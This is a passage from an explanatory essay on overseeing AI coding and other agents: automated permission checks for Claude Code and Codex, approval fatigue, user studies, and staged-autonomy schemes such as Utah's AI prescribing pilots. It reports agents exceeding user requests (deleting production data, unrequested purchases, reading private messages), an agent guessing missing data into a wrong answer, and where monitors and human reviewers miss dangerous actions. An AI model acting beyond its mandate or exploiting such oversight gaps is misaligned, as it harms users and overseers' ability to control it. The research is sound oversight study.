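The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic's engineers removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the checking model to make a bad decision, much as written explanations led medical students to choose wrong treatments.

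In tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

Some products combine several limits on autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

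### What changes with experience

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) analysed how people's supervision of Claude Code varied with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced people also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work Claude does between a user's message and its next stop), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

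Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each action, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 69% of 107 software practitioners likewise reported that they interrupt, redirect or stop their agents.

However, the interruptions are weak evidence of vigilance. In a sample of 500,000, only 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some people stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone. The rate could also rise without anyone becoming more watchful, because people who switch off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. Experienced users may also give the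 agent harder tasks, which need more input.

Claude also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions, and it did so more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. In about 35% of its stops, Claude offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not have stopped at the right moments.

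### Calibrated trust, habit or selection

Experienced users may have learned where the agent is reliable, which would be calibrated trust, or they may have tired of approval prompts. Or the people who keep using an agent may be those who wanted it to run freely from the start.

The last possibility, selection, usually gets too little attention. The February figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users probably differ from those who tried the product and left. Developers also differ greatly in how much autonomy they give agents. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, and differences between kinds of work for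 only 2.1%. If developers who favour autonomy also use agents more, average autonomy will rise with experience even if nobody changes their mind. The default setting matters too, because some beginners wanted fewer prompts but had not yet changed the setting.

Following the same people over time removes much of the selection problem. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from about 1.0 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.8 in their latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

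Yu and colleagues think habit best explains why reviewers approved more code and commented less over time. But code with fewer faults would have the same effect, and companies updated the agents during the study. Approval followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is some evidence against better code as the explanation. Each reviewer's experience grows as time passes, though, so the two effects are hard to separate.

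In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of those asked about approval prompts said they had grown less careful, and fewer than half said they read the prompts carefully. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. An adaptive agent that stopped asking about deletions because the user had approved the last 20 might be responding to the user's fatigue.

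The evidence for calibrated trust is the weakest. Calibrated users would relax mainly where the agent is reliable or they have other protection. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated with more safeguards, and these developers tended to approve actions without close review more often. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. Developers of safety-critical systems reported more such approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from a single survey, but if experienced users were becoming better calibrated, one might expect to see some sign of it here.

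### Approved prompts and rejected plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of prompts about single actions but rejected 39% of plans. The 97% approval rate does not prove that users were careless. If three commands in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused exactly those three would approve 99.7%.

The difference between the two figures suggests that people read plans more closely, perhaps because they have more to say about them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and estimated that people made 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A plan, like the question from Horvitz's email assistant, concerns what the user wants, while a prompt about a command raises a question of fact that the user may be unable to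 answer. Many rejected plans were probably harmless proposals that the user wanted done differently. Asking users to approve plans is therefore a good way to check whether the agent understands the task, but it can't replace checking the commands.

Approval prompts can also leave out information the user needs to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows the agent to run whatever code the file contains.

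Many users had stopped reviewing commands one by one. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permissions or told the software not to ask again about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost any program an agent could write. Without an automated check, commands from these users' agents would often run unchecked.

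### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare people with its automated check, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

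The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the automated check blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that the check allowed. Both therefore stopped the same 137 commands.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
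| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command is stopped whenever the person refuses it or the check blocks it, the two together stop 943 commands. That is 800 more than the person stops alone and six more than the check stops alone, the latter an increase from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People also refused only 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. People and the check seem to miss some of the same commands, so having a person review what the check lets through is a weaker safeguard than the overall figure of 13.6% suggests. In the earlier ask-or-act example, with an error in 1% of actions, asking about every action that had passed such a check would avoid only about 0.6 of expected harm, against a loss of 5 from asking.

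Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Even the early rate was low, so fewer prompts alone would probably not make people reliable.

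The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen. A programmer looking after a customer database might well be more careful, but would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match the check.

A more serious reservation is that Anthropic built the check, commissioned the comparison and benefits commercially when agents can run for longer. A check will also do better on the kinds of danger its designers had in mind. The developer Simon Willison accepted that an automated check is better than constant prompts, but noted that this one still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which is sensible only if they review more carefully than the testers did.

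### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded the harm in each session and judged whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

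These users chose manual approval or the automated check rather than being randomly assigned. Those who chose manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier, which would make the automated check look better than it is.

The percentages also don't account for how often each kind of session was flagged. If the safety systems flagged sessions that used the automated check 2.6 times as often as the other kind, serious harm would be equally common among all sessions of both kinds. This comparison is therefore much weaker evidence than the tester study, in which the person and the check judged the same commands.

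### When control returns to the user

When the check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. This is a form of adaptive autonomy. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would take about 5,000 actions to reach 20 blocks, so in a shorter session a switch to manual approval usually means something unusual is happening.

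The handover therefore gives the user the hardest decisions, often after a long period with nothing to approve, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about. The tester study suggests that users could make these decisions badly. People approved 800 of the 937 commands that the check blocked, so they would have stopped only 137 if the check had asked them instead of blocking. A warning that the check had found a problem might have made them more careful, but the study did not test that.

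In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) more directly tests passing suspicious actions to a person. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's requests, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Some participants were asked to approve each action, some saw only those an AI model passed on to them, and some set rules in advance.

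| Arrangement | Unrequested actions stopped |
|---|---|
| Approving every action | 60% |
| Automated review, with doubtful actions passed to the person | 54% |
| Rules set in advance | 40% |

Instead of blocking the seven unrequested actions, the automated review passed them all on to people, who approved 46%. The rules did worst largely because people set 81% of them to "ask me" and then approved most of the requests.

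Yan's participants, who saw at most 18 prompts in plain language and had no other work to do, still stopped a far larger share than the professional testers did. Not every approval was a mistake. Nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people might welcome.

### Comparable figures from OpenAI

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of OpenAI's automated check with 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted a user under manual approval. The check approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. As in Claude Code, repeated refusals stop the agent.

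The check also refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. This is close to Anthropic's 89%, but the cases were different and OpenAI did not test people on them. The figures support the claim that such a check can greatly reduce interruptions, but they don't show how its decisions compare with a person's.

### User studies of overseeing agents

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. The research came from Microsoft and the University of Washington, so it is independent of Anthropic and OpenAI, but Microsoft also made Magentic-UI.

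In the first of three studies, 12 people ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the child's ticket price, so it guessed, and only three people noticed.

The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the supporting evidence. Another 12 people used both this display and the ordinary one to judge finished tasks, half of which had wrong answers.

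| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more. Accuracy rose slightly, entirely because people rejected fewer correct answers. They also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, perhaps because the green ticks beside the requirements reassured them. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it provides no evidence that a clearer record of the agent's work is enough.

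These people caught over half of the wrong answers, compared with 13.6% for the testers. They had been told to look for errors and spent about four minutes on each task, which would not be feasible for several hundred prompts. The testers were busy with other work when the dangerous prompt appeared.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short programs with a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs contained a fault that the supplied tests did not reveal. People fixed 28 of 71 such faults, and in 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they found the fault. People found 12 of 24 hidden faults when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but a visible failure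 seems to make people more careful only briefly.

The share of faults that programmers found rose with their Python skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If that holds for Claude Code, people may supervise an agent differently after 750 sessions without being better at catching its mistakes.

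## Rules that grant autonomy in stages

Users of coding agents mostly decide when to stop approving each action. A written scheme can instead set out how much evidence an agent needs before it gains autonomy, who judges that evidence, and what would make it lose that autonomy. Few such schemes are in force, and two are in Utah, where a state office can suspend parts of the law for companies that want to test AI.

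### Two prescribing pilots in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began to let an AI system from the company Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
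2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI prescribes and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The legal basis is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a 12-month contract between that office, the state's licensing division and the company. It grants relief from certain rules and is explicitly not an endorsement. The company can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the AI's decisions, so it still has a reason to prevent errors after physicians stop approving each decision. But prices start at $4.99 a month, which buys very little of a physician's time, so the company also has a strong interest in reaching the third stage. It therefore makes sense that the company can't loosen the safety protocol alone and that all the parties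 must sign any change.

An earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, covers prescription renewals for chronic conditions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), physicians review every renewal in the first phase, and reviewers score each disagreement between physician and AI for its risk to the patient. The AI must show "consistent safety" before physicians switch to reviewing renewals soon after the AI issues them, and later to reviewing random samples. The first phase covers 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the later samples cover about 10% of prescriptions, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary.

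Control can return to people in two ways. The AI has to pass individual cases to a physician if they are complex, fall outside the guidelines or involve conflicting information. The state also receives monthly reports and can modify or cancel the whole pilot. Officials have to judge whether the AI has achieved "consistent safety" because the term has no numerical threshold.

That judgement is already in dispute. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting that nobody had consulted the board and urging the state to suspend the renewals pilot immediately. Officials refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the reported incidents posed at most a minor-to-moderate risk to patients. The officials' answer is reasonable for the first phase if the physicians review carefully, but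 it doesn't settle whether the AI should move on to the later phases.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose physicians find no errors in the first 100 acne prescriptions. If the AI's true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)^100. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%, so the record is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3% at 95% confidence. For 500 cases without errors, the limit is 0.6%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates this limit and gives 1.2% for the 250 renewals in each drug class.

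These limits assume that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only a share *d*, the limit is 1/*d* times as high.

| Share of errors that reviewers notice | Highest compatible error rate after 100 clean cases | After 500 clean cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 13.6% | 21.7% | 4.4% |

The last row uses the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. Physicians whose main task is checking prescriptions should do much better, but reviewers' attention can decline when they see few errors. The state could measure *d* by planting some wrong prescriptions and stopping them before they reach a pharmacy. The physicians would know that this happens. They could also choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice.

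An agent that isn't good enough can easily pass a short trial. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting 100 cases in a row right. If the company may fix something and start again after each failure, but the fixes don't help, the chance of doing so within three attempts is 75%. A scheme that sends an agent back a stage should therefore count the failed attempts too.

Reviewers need far more cases to detect rare, serious errors. An AI that makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 prescriptions would have a 61% chance of making none in 500. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, reviewers would need about 30,000 clean cases. Five hundred cases may be enough for acne creams, where most mistakes probably cause irritation or delay, but would not be enough for insulin.

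Sampling is also slow to detect a decline. If the error rate rises to 1% and physicians review 10% of prescriptions, the AI will on average issue about 1,000 prescriptions, ten of them wrong, by the time a reviewer sees the first error.

### Levels in European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also has levels for AI. In its 2024 guidance, level 1 is AI that assists a person, level 2 is a person and an AI working as a team, and level 3 is advanced automation that works with little or no supervision. A system doesn't move up a level by performing well in service. The guidance, which was not binding law, set detailed objectives only for the first two levels.

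To get a system approved, a company assigns it a level and must show that it meets the objectives for that level before it enters service. The regulator decides whether the evidence, which comes mainly from design records and testing, is sufficient. Systems are not automatically moved to a lower level, but regulators have other powers over products that prove unsafe. For example, EASA grounded the 737 MAX in Europe in 2019.

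This approach requires more evidence before anyone is exposed to the system, while Utah's gathers evidence from supervised use with real patients. Aviation regulators have good reason to prefer the first approach, because 100 supervised flights can't show whether a failure occurs once in a million flights.

### Proposals for earning autonomy

The most widely supported proposal is in the consensus report from a May 2026 AI safety meeting in Singapore. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the report, which recommends that agents earn greater autonomy by demonstrating reliability instead of receiving it by default. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that analyse satellite images after disasters. Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent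 may operate. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) sets the autonomy level of uncrewed naval boats separately for each kind of action.

| Proposal | Evidence | Who decides | What reduces autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore principle | The agent's performance in use | Developers judge when to relax approvals; the organisation using the agent sets its level | Conditions that this organisation chooses |
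| Angelidis and colleagues | Repeated tests, past disasters, then live work | The emergency service sets the thresholds | Failing a test, or any drift in performance |
| Feng and colleagues | How much the agent involves its user | An independent body | A change of model, tools or setting can void the certificate |
| van Tuijn and colleagues | How sensitive each action is, not the agent's record | People who configure the boats before a mission | Switching an action back to human approval |

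The Singapore principle has broad support partly because it leaves others the difficult task of deciding how many successes justify dropping an approval prompt and how many failures should bring it back.

Angelidis and colleagues propose much more specific stages. An agent would first repeat benchmark tasks, including some that no one could answer from the images, such as mapping a flood under thick cloud. Next it would work through archived disasters, and the service would compare its maps with those that analysts delivered at the time. The agent would then run alongside analysts during live events without releasing anything. Its maps would enter the normal quality checks only after that, and it would act alone only on minor tasks such as screening out cloudy images.

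One of their measures is the chance that several runs of the same task are all correct. If an agent gets a map right in eight of ten runs, its accuracy is 80%, but the chance that three runs picked at random from those ten are all correct is 47%. An emergency service that needs the same answer every time should care more about the second figure.

Angelidis and colleagues also examined 12 published benchmark studies. Only one study repeated its runs, three included unanswerable tasks, and none measured whether the agents' confidence matched their accuracy. In one of the studies, Claude Sonnet 4 solved the largest share of answerable tasks (55%) but rejected only 17% of the unanswerable ones, while o4-mini rejected 90%. Both models date from 2025, so the scores are out of date, but they show that an agent can be better than others at solving tasks and worse at declining those that can't be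 solved. Angelidis and colleagues conclude that current evidence supports only the two lowest of Feng's five user roles, operator and collaborator. Newer models may well deserve more autonomy, but the missing tests would have to be run to find out.

To get an autonomy certificate, a developer would submit a working agent and an *autonomy case*, a documented argument that the agent never exceeds a given level of autonomy. The independent body would then run its own private tests. A certificate for the approver role would confirm that the agent stops for approval before consequential actions, but not that its proposals are good or that the person approving them would notice a bad one. A regulator could use such certificates to check that an agent keeps to its current stage, but would need separate evidence of reliability before giving it more autonomy.

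Van Tuijn and colleagues began with two designs for supervising a fleet of boats. In one, the software proposed tasks for the operator to choose from. In the other, the operator set goals and the software chose and carried out the tasks. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario that grew more urgent, and they did not clearly prefer either design throughout. The researchers then built a mixed version, which two other experts evaluated. Its software gathers and interprets information largely by itself and handles routine manoeuvres, but prompts the operator about actions that could endanger people or escalate a conflict. Feedback from four experts can help improve the design, but a study this small can't show that it is safe.

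The mixed design also has a serious flaw. In one description of its "human-approved" setting, the software may carry out a safety-critical action when a visible countdown expires, even if the operator hasn't answered. Zabolotnii's rule against treating silence as approval would forbid this.

### Routine records and rare cases

An agent earns most of its record on ordinary cases, but the worst harm may come from unusual ones. Suppose one acne patient in 200 has a condition that makes a treatment on the AI's list unsafe. There is a 61% chance that the first 100 patients include no one with the condition, and the first 500 would include two or three on average. Even if the AI handled three such patients correctly, its failure rate for patients with the condition could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. A good overall record would therefore be almost no evidence that the AI is safe for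 these patients.

Testers don't have to wait for rare cases to turn up. They can write them or take them from archives, as Angelidis and colleagues propose to do with past disasters. Medical schools similarly test students on diseases they may not see for years. This is a strong defence of staged grants where people know which rare cases matter, but it doesn't help with dangers nobody has thought of.

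Keeping separate records also helps. Under the rule of 250 renewals per drug class, good results with blood-pressure tablets don't count towards the AI's autonomy with antidepressants. But the classes have to match the way the AI fails. If its errors depend on the patient's kidney function and not on the drug, 250 clean renewals in every class might not reveal the problem.

Another response is to limit what the agent can do as its autonomy rises. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* recommends this because people have fewer chances to correct an agent that works alone. The agent might prepare changes that someone can still amend, and hand over cases outside its permitted scope. Utah similarly restricts the acne AI to a short list and keeps controlled substances and new prescriptions out of the renewals pilot. Such fixed limits seem more dependable than asking the AI to recognise unusual cases,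 since an AI that misses what is unusual about a patient won't call a physician.

### When the model changes

If a company replaces the underlying model after the 400th patient, the first 400 cases come from a system that is no longer in use, and the new version may fail where the old one was reliable. Feng and colleagues would require a developer to renew the certificate after such a change, with a faster procedure for minor updates. Liu and colleagues likewise recommend a new risk assessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change.

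Starting again from zero after every update would be the safest rule for judging the new version. But an agent whose developer updates it every month might then never leave the first stage, and the company would have a reason to postpone updates that fix known errors.

Comparing the two versions allows part of the old version's record to count as evidence about the new one. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree. Suppose the old version made no errors in 500 reviewed cases, so its error rate is probably below 0.6%. If both versions make the same decision in 1,000 archived cases, they probably disagree in fewer than 0.3% of cases. The new version's error rate is therefore probably below 0.9%, although confidence in this combined limit could be as low as 90%. If the versions disagree in ten cases, physicians can examine those ten closely instead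 of reviewing hundreds of new patients. This works only if the archived cases resemble future ones and the physicians' reviews of the old version were sound.

An update that changes many decisions should send the agent back to an earlier stage. The company must then have enough people to resume the work. If the acne service were treating 1,000 new patients a week and each review took three minutes, a return to full approval would need 50 hours of a physician's time every week. A company that no longer has those physicians would have to turn patients away, so officials may hesitate to order a return to full approval because of a few doubtful cases. The state could avoid this by requiring the company to keep enough reviewers available, or by capping patients at the number its reviewers could handle.
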